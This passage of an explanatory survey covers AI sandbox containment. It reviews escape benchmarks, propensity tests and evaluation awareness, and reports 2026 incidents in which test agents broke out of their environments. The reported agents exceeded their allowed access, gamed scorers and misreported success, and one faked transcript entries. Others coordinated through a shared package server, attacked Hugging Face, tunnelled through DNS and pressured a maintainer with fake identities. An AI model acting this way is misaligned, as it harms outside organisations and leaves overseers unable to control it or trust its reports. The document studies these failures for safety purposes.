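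All the enforcement methods in the survey depend on someone writing the policy correctly. Maass and colleagues had found a similar neglect of usability ten years earlier. The record since then, from Linux packagers to Claude Code users who allow almost any command, suggests that people often get policies wrong.

The last gap Rashidi identifies concerns overeager agents. One study found that agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases under realistic instructions. This figure is unrelated to the 17% for Claude Code's reviewer, which measures how often the reviewer misses an agent overstepping. None of the survey's papers on access control addresses such actions. An access rule can stop an agent from opening off-limits files, but if the user has given the agent a whole folder, the rule doesn't specify which files the user wanted changed.

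## 2024 to 2026: testing whether models can break out

Human researchers found most of the known weaknesses in products such as Cowork and Codex. A model that can find such weaknesses itself is much harder to contain, so developers and governments now test whether models can escape a sandbox and whether they would do so without being asked. Most tests of ability tell the model to escape, so they reveal little about whether it would try on its own.

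### A broken challenge

OpenAI (2024) describes an early, accidental escape in the system card, or safety report, for its o1 models. OpenAI was testing a version of o1-preview that lacked the released model's safety training. The tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In one challenge, a bug in OpenAI's test software prevented the container with the vulnerable system from starting.

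While looking for the missing container, the model found Docker's manager, which it could reach because of a misconfiguration. It briefly tried to repair the challenge, and when that failed, it used the manager to get the flag.

OpenAI had not relied on the container or the virtual machine around it for security, and reports that the wider test environment stayed secure. It called the behaviour benign because it expects models to do this kind of troubleshooting, but it also saw elements of power seeking because the model responded to an impossible goal by gaining more access.

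The model needed little hacking skill to do this. OpenAI rated o1-preview's cybersecurity risk as low. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, the final version solved 43% of high-school-level challenges, none at university level and 7% at professional level. The version that used the manager did about as well. Most of the solutions found by o1-preview and a smaller related model were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. OpenAI later reported that it had not seen the finished o1 exploit its cybersecurity tests in this way.

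### Eighteen weakened containers

One incident is not enough to measure how reliably models escape. To test this, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). The model runs commands in a container inside a virtual machine. To pass, it has to leave the container and read a flag stored in the virtual machine's files. If it succeeds, the virtual machine still separates it from real systems.

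The test has 18 tasks, and the researchers built a known weakness into each. Four tasks concern Kubernetes, eight concern the software and settings that run a single container, and six concern the kernel. The researchers left out hardware flaws, hypervisor flaws, and attempts to persuade people.

The model was told that it was in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness the container had. Nobody was monitoring it, so it did not have to hide. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced security professional would need, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. Each model tried each task five times and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write).

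The large models usually escaped in tasks at levels 1 and 2, which would take a professional less than half an hour. Some of these tasks tested the three settings that cancel a container's isolation: privileged mode, a writable host folder and access to the container manager. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs. No model succeeded at levels 4 and 5. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

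Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them. If each attempt at a task has an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. Success rates also rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a model that fails at one token limit may succeed at a higher one.

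Telling the models which weakness was present helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 considerably when the budget was small, which suggests that finding the weakness was much of the difficulty. With a larger budget, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

### Failures that do not show inability

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of all its runs, compared with 50% for its predecessor, GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made GPT-5.2 a less capable agent, but they could not check this without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

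The paper's analysis of the transcripts suggests that GPT-5.2's low score may partly reflect reluctance. GPT-5.2 initially refused four of the 18 tasks, and in 92% of its failed runs it stopped trying before it had used up its tokens, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early. This matters when such a score is used to choose a sandbox, because a different prompt or further training might remove the reluctance and leave the ability.

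Models' own reports of success were also unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 reported success in 87% of its failed runs. The researchers avoided this problem by counting a run as a success only if the model submitted the correct flag.

The models also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended. At least two used default login details left in the virtual machine, and another used a kernel flaw that was present only because the researchers had set up that kernel for a different weakness. The researchers replaced the login details and removed the unnecessary kernel features. AISI takes this as evidence that even security-conscious designers can easily leave gaps. It also shows why a containment test needs a second, independent barrier.

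### The results two months later

The public version of the test soon became too easy for newer models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Marchand and colleagues report in their revised paper that Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks, including those that no earlier model had solved.

The newer models had up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit, so some of the improvement may come from the larger budget. The longer runs also revealed a new kind of failure, in which the model crashed its own sandbox while trying to get out.

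| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 (65%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 (47%) |

If Mythos Preview made five attempts at each task, as the original models did, its 14 failures mean it escaped in about 84% of runs. It might have done better if its sandbox had not crashed. The crashes typically came about a tenth of the way through the run.

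Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because it would attract attention in real use and stop the agent from doing anything more. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model can reach a file. But in some cases the whole virtual machine stopped responding, which would also have stopped any other containers on it. Other users of that machine would have wanted the sandbox to prevent this too.

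The tasks used only known flaws that the researchers had deliberately introduced. The results therefore show what models can do with a badly configured or unpatched container, but not how common such weaknesses are or how well a correctly configured container would hold. Marchand and colleagues still advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to restrict the program further.

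### Three rounds against a virtual machine

That advice depends on the virtual machine being much harder to escape than a container. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits tested this in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). He told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox, running on his own Linux computer. After each success, he updated the computer and let the agent try again.

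In the first round, the agent found that the host's kernel had a flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. No public exploit existed, so the agent wrote one. About an hour after it started, the exploit crashed the host instead of giving the agent access. Dinaburg counted this as an escape because he was sure a little more work would have fixed the exploit, but Marchand and colleagues would have counted it as a failure.

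Dinaburg then installed the latest kernel that his version of Linux offered. This time the agent got out through two flaws in the software that gives virtual machines network access. The software's developers had already fixed both, but the fixes had not reached Dinaburg's computer. One flaw had no entry in the public vulnerability list, so people who apply only listed security fixes could easily have missed its fix.

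For the last round, Dinaburg built the newest versions of the QEMU emulator and the networking software himself, including only the QEMU features he needed. The agent escaped reliably by combining three zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) with a kernel flaw. The fix for the kernel flaw had not reached his version of Linux because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security problem.

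The agent worked for about 12 hours with very little help, abandoning approaches that failed and looking for others. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer when it froze. The agent found the flaws and combined them without an expert directing it, which considerably weakens Wojtczuk's argument that the need for several flaws protects virtual machines. Removing unneeded features from QEMU, in line with Wojtczuk's 2014 advice, did not stop the agent.

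### The limits of one trial

Dinaburg tested one computer running an older version of Debian Linux, which he prefers because it changes slowly. Large cloud companies often use smaller, specialised virtual machines or gVisor, and his results do not show how well those would contain a model.

He also started the agent on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine from there, because he expected that its attempts would crash the virtual machine. He knew that the agent could cheat this way but reasoned that he could check the final exploit for cheating. An agent confined inside the virtual machine from the start would have had a harder job, if only because a crash might have ended its work.

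Some of the host's protections against processor leaks such as Spectre were switched off. The agent noticed and tried to read the host's memory through the hardware, but found the method too unreliable, so the missing protections probably did not decide the outcome. AppArmor, another protection, stopped the agent from completing an attack on the host's printing service.

Dinaburg concludes that people can "no longer assume" that a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. This is a more careful claim than his title, which suggests that virtual machines will fail. One successful trial is enough to support his conclusion, but not to show how often such agents would escape.

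Anthropic's experience looks more reassuring. In May 2026 it reported that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had held in its products. This is compatible with Dinaburg's result, because Anthropic was describing agents that mostly did ordinary work, whereas Dinaburg told a specialised model to attack. Anthropic also wrote before Dinaburg had access to GPT 5.6-Cyber, and Cowork uses Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors instead of QEMU. A standard component's good record is strong evidence that it resists accidents and familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist a capable agent that spends hours looking for a new flaw.

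Anthropic's models have also escaped other organisations' sandboxes. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during testing, an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### Whether a model leaves without being told to

To measure whether a model is inclined to escape, a test has to give it the opportunity without instructing it to. Anthropic does this by giving models routine work in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is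 the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone but has stronger safeguards against misuse.

Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an Anthropic test of this kind. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives further details. Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, inside a stronger outer one. Each scenario places something useful outside the weakened sandbox, such as a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The instructions may describe the work as urgent, but they do not ask or authorise the model to leave. The models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

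Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. Mythos 5 showed misaligned use in 25.8% of more than 1,700 scenarios, according to Loupia (2026) in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Help Net Security's figures count any use of outside files or credentials, which would explain why they are higher.

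However, the newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They had become much less likely to misuse what they found, but the sandbox's owner may still object to the access itself. The policy was supposed to keep them in, and an agent that reads a confidential file learns its contents even if it does nothing more.

Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models behave better. Its researchers think training examples and practice tasks with clear boundaries may have helped.

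Instructions also reduced how often the models reached outside the sandbox. When Anthropic told them what kind of sandbox they were in and what it was meant to restrict, and asked them to stop and report if they lacked access, they did so 68% to 96% less often. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic then added the reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

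The effect of the instruction suggests that many of these models left because nobody had made the boundary clear. But an instruction offers less protection when an attacker has redirected the model through prompt injection, because the model may no longer follow it. Anthropic says that these measures cannot replace correct settings and patches, and that the rates in its tests are not estimates of the risk in ordinary use.

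### Models that suspect a test

Behaviour in ordinary use is difficult to estimate, partly because models often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A test result combines the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it does not. Suppose that it suspects a test in a share *s* of cases. If it leaves the sandbox at a rate *a* in those cases and *b* in the rest, the test measures

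*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

If *s* is 96% and the measured rate is 3.1%, *b* could be anywhere from zero to about 78%. It reaches 78% (0.031 ÷ 0.04) if the model never leaves when it suspects a test. If suspicion makes no difference to the model, *a* and *b* are both 3.1%.

The 78% does not estimate what Mythos 5.2 would do, because the two figures come from different tests and a model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. The calculation shows only that, when a model is nearly always suspicious, researchers can learn very little from a low measured rate about the cases where it is not. Running the same test more times would not solve this. Researchers would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or some way to find out how its suspicion affects its choices.

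Anthropic has looked for signs of such an effect. In behavioural tests, its researchers examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity, which can reveal suspicions that the model does not express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the researchers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rates for the model's suspicion.

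Models that suspect they are being tested can behave worse as well as better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a test. In the simulations, the model frequently decided that its targets were simulated, giving invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

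They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulation may do the same things there. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since the model might have behaved well only because it suspected a test. Similarly, in tests of ability, one successful escape proves that a model can get out of a particular sandbox, but a failure may mean only that it had too few tokens or was unwilling to try.

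Running a capable agent safely requires a strong boundary, even if the agent's escape rate is low. AISI (2026) applies this to its own work and insists that test environments must prevent harm even if the models inside behave unexpectedly.

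## May to September 2026: agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that agents in their tests had also acted against real organisations. In September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a restricted environment, although OpenAI had strengthened its defences since July.

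The first incident is the most fully documented. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

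METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates the three researchers could examine and could remove confidential details. The transcripts were so long that AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

### Isolated runs and a shared package server

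OpenAI ran each training or test task in its own container. The agent inside had a programmer's usual tools, and separate controls restricted outgoing network traffic. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing through a central cache. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone in most tasks.

Agents often needed to install software. OpenAI ran its own package server, using JFrog's Artifactory, to limit the containers' direct contact with the internet. The server fetched packages from public sites and passed them on to the containers. This also made installation more reliable.

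The server connected the runs to one another and could itself reach the internet. Many runs used the same login. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory's makers did not design it to keep users' activity separate. Agents could see what others were installing even before any of them tried to communicate.

### From a missing file to a message board

On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the files. It failed, but left a file of its own on the server.

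Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on the package server asking for it. On 13 May, other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

The agents did this without exploiting any vulnerability, using the login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. The login was too broad an exception because it also let them leave files for others to read, which fetching packages doesn't require. This turned the server into what Lampson would have called a storage channel.

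By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to make it contact the internet for them, partly by using information from the message board. That day, agents in an unrelated experiment were allowed to browse through the central cache, but also used it to write to Hugging Face with login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

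### The server before and after its repair

In June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. On 26 June agents in this test found a previously unknown flaw that gave them administrator rights over the package server. They created accounts for later use and installed extensions that let them run commands on the server.

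The agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised accounts and extensions and took the server offline. They rebuilt it, which erased the message board. They also removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the paths that the agents had used to become administrators.

The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached a public website through the server just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. Later that day they had a new message board, this time made by creating folders on the server and writing messages in the folder names. Wijk and colleagues say this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

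The repair had dealt with a compromised server, but agents in separate runs still shared a server. As long as they shared it, they could look for some other feature that one agent could change and another could see.

On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their containers. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet from there. It then got out through the package server, whose traffic the controls had to allow.

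### The intrusion at Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them along with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process datasets. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that the agents went from controlling one worker to having high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

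Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but did not know whose they were.

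OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI detected the problem itself on 19 July, six days after the intrusion, when agents were attacking its internal systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke these details, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

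Containment did little to end the attack. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

After the agents were stopped, keys and code from their attack on the shared package server remained there. On 19 July, agents that ran a different model and had taken no part in the attack found the keys and code and used them to gain administrator access again.

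### Why the agents kept trying

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Some probably had no solution, because a test's designers can't easily tell whether every flaw they include can be exploited.

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a flag that it should be able to obtain only by exploiting the flaw. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the flaws. But they had read the test's published description and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this improved the agents' scores.

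OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. If so, protecting the answers better would not have removed the motive.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. OpenAI's training had probably encouraged this kind of behavior. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and earned a reward. During one of the training runs for the main model in the attack, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often.

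Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. The message was much like a prompt injection, except that no outsider wrote it.

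Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But the refusals did little to contain the activity, because hundreds of other agents continued.

### The signals that OpenAI saw

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools noticed the agents' activity at least three times before the attack.

| Date | What they noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The sighting did not lead to a wider response |
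| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package server | OpenAI repaired the server and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later |

The responders on 27 June already knew that agents were communicating through the server and using it to reach other systems. Yet OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or how much the communication mattered. They repaired the server without knowing that agents in separate runs had been working together for weeks.

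OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, which is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI refined its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident, so the incident is an easy test for them. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who investigated one let the test continue.

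The records may not be entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases they found were small experiments, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the outside researchers received. Either way, a monitor needs records from a place the agent cannot alter.

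### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding of three incidents across six runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Four of those runs affected the same organisation. The earliest dated from April.

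Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, explains that Claude models were given a hacking exercise and told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they were in fact online, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

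These agents did not have to defeat a network barrier, because it was missing. They also had a better excuse than OpenAI's agents, since they had been told that any target they found was fictional. But that explains their behaviour only until they had reason to doubt what they had been told. According to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026), the three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

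Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how likely a model is to attack a real system when it can, because the review covered runs in which internet access was only a possibility. The review was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the transcripts missed a group of runs that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

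### A British test with the internet left open

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that it could measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

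In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier to stop the agent.

Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the 10 runs do not establish a failure rate of 8%.

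The agents had also found a way to share information between runs. One left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed them. AISI had put its agents in virtual machines to separate them from its other systems, but the agents could all reach GitHub, just as OpenAI's agents could all reach the package server.

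AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The team found the traffic through general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself as it ran.

AISI stresses that the agents did not escape from a sandbox. None of them tried to break out of its virtual machine. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The policy allowed internet access, so the failure was in AISI's judgement that this access was an acceptable risk. AISI admits that it had made that judgement for earlier models and did not revisit it quickly enough. It is now building finer network controls for these tests, as well as monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

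### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI first slowed its work in response to the Hugging Face incident and to signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

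A month later, on 20 September, a research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes what the agent did next. It tried the search tool it had been given and failed. It then tried to reach several public search engines directly, but the network controls blocked it, and it began to test whether it could reach the internet at all. It found one open route, the DNS service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to exchange messages with a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France and, after getting an answer, moved on to the clues in its task.

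This time OpenAI's monitoring raised its highest-level alarm about 12 minutes after the first reply from outside, and a person was looking at the case three minutes later. But the system that should have stopped the training automatically failed, and staff were unsure whether the run had stopped. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that it continued for about two and a half hours, until someone shut it down by hand.

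OpenAI then discovered that agents had tried the same route before and that its monitors had underrated the severity of some of those attempts. A separate tool for spotting unusual DNS traffic did not cover this training environment.

OpenAI stopped training, testing or otherwise using its most capable models with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) confirms that OpenAI linked the pause to the escape of 20 September. The announcement is easy to confuse with a disclosure made hours earlier. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents took public information from the financial regulator's site and posted it elsewhere. None of these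 cases appeared to expose private information.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made since July had not been enough. That is true of the network filter and the automatic shutdown, but the monitoring had improved a great deal from July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were online.

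### Whether misconfiguration explains the cases

The agents reached outside their test environments for different reasons. Anthropic attributes its July cases to a misconfigured test, but that does not explain all the others.

| Case | How agents reached the outside | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Through the shared package server | A server shared too widely, and flaws unknown to its maker |
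| Anthropic, three cases disclosed in July | Through a connection left open by mistake | A misconfigured network |
| AISI, July | Through internet access that AISI had given them | A deliberately permissive test |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Through DNS | A gap in the network filter |

Anthropic's cases were misconfigurations, meaning that a setting differed from what the owner intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts them with AISI's cases, where the internet access was deliberate. AISI did misconfigure some task instructions, which led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

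Poor maintenance explains OpenAI's July incident least well. The shared login and the package server were part of the design and worked as OpenAI had planned. The agents then used flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI corrected the settings it knew to be unsafe, but agents were back on the internet within two days. Poor maintenance did play some part later, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's machines on 19 July through a kernel flaw that was already public.

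The September escape comes closer to misconfiguration, since OpenAI had meant to block all such traffic but overlooked one service. OpenAI had also left the environment out of a monitoring tool. However, a gap like this does no harm if the program inside never looks for it. This agent was working on an ordinary task, identifying a blogger, and tried one route after another until it found the gap.

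After any escape, someone can say that a different setting would have prevented it. If that is enough to call the escape a misconfiguration, then every escape in fifty years was one, and the word no longer distinguishes a careless owner from one who faced an unknown flaw.

### "Rogue AI" or a security failure

Many news reports described the agents as having gone rogue, including Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, about the AISI tests. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* warns against such descriptions, especially as they influence regulation, because some of the agents had been given internet access or very vague instructions. It advises judging each case on its details.

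Security specialists could recognise much of what went wrong. Many programs shared one login, although Saltzer and Schroeder had advised designers in 1975 to share as little as possible between users who might harm one another. Staff also let a suspicious test continue, and nobody made sure that the emergency shutdown worked. In *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, Rosenquist (2026) doubts that the AI companies understand cybersecurity well enough and argues that technical brilliance is no substitute for experience in it.

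The test conditions also made the agents more dangerous than they would be in a product. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons.

Hugging Face discovered the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. This is hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt, which some commentators suspected, according to Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

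OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and they aimed nearly all their deception at an automatic scorer. AISI's agent deceived real people, but it was also trying to complete its assigned task. "Rogue" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the agents had turned against their developers. The agents also disagreed among themselves, got in one another's way and sometimes refused to continue.

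In these cases, the agents under test searched for a way out, told one another about it and continued after recognising that they had no permission. In an ordinary security failure, an outsider finds the hole or a faulty program stumbles into it. Security mistakes explain how the agents were able to leave, but not why an agent looking for a blogger's name would spend its time testing the network.

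Someone who sees this only as a security failure will close the holes, as OpenAI did in early July, while someone who sees it only as rogue AI will try to train better behaviour. OpenAI plans to do both.

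## 2002 to 2026: containment in proposals for more capable AI

People were proposing ways to confine highly capable AI more than twenty years before the escapes of 2026. Early proponents assumed that engineers could build a secure box, while critics worried that someone would let the AI out. Later, researchers began to ask what the box would be made of and what it would share with the outside world.

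### Talking the gatekeeper round

One popular idea was to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied that an AI more intelligent than any human would persuade the programmers to let it out. When people told him that nothing an AI said could change their minds, he offered to test that claim.

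In two experiments in 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They talked in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper kept the AI in, he would win $10 in the first experiment or $20 in the second. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI without giving a reason. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

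The players agreed to keep the conversations secret so that nobody could read them and decide that they themselves would have held firm. As a result, nobody can check why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they show that some people who feel certain can change their minds within hours, even when the other player is only human.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote afterwards also exclude a route that later proved important. If the gatekeeper refuses to release the AI but gives it an internet connection meant only for reading, an escape through that connection does not count as a win, because Yudkowsky was testing whether the gatekeeper would knowingly set the AI free. A real AI could still escape this way, since even a request to read a page can carry information out. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got out through a service meant for fetching software, without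 having to persuade anyone to release them.

### Narrower channels

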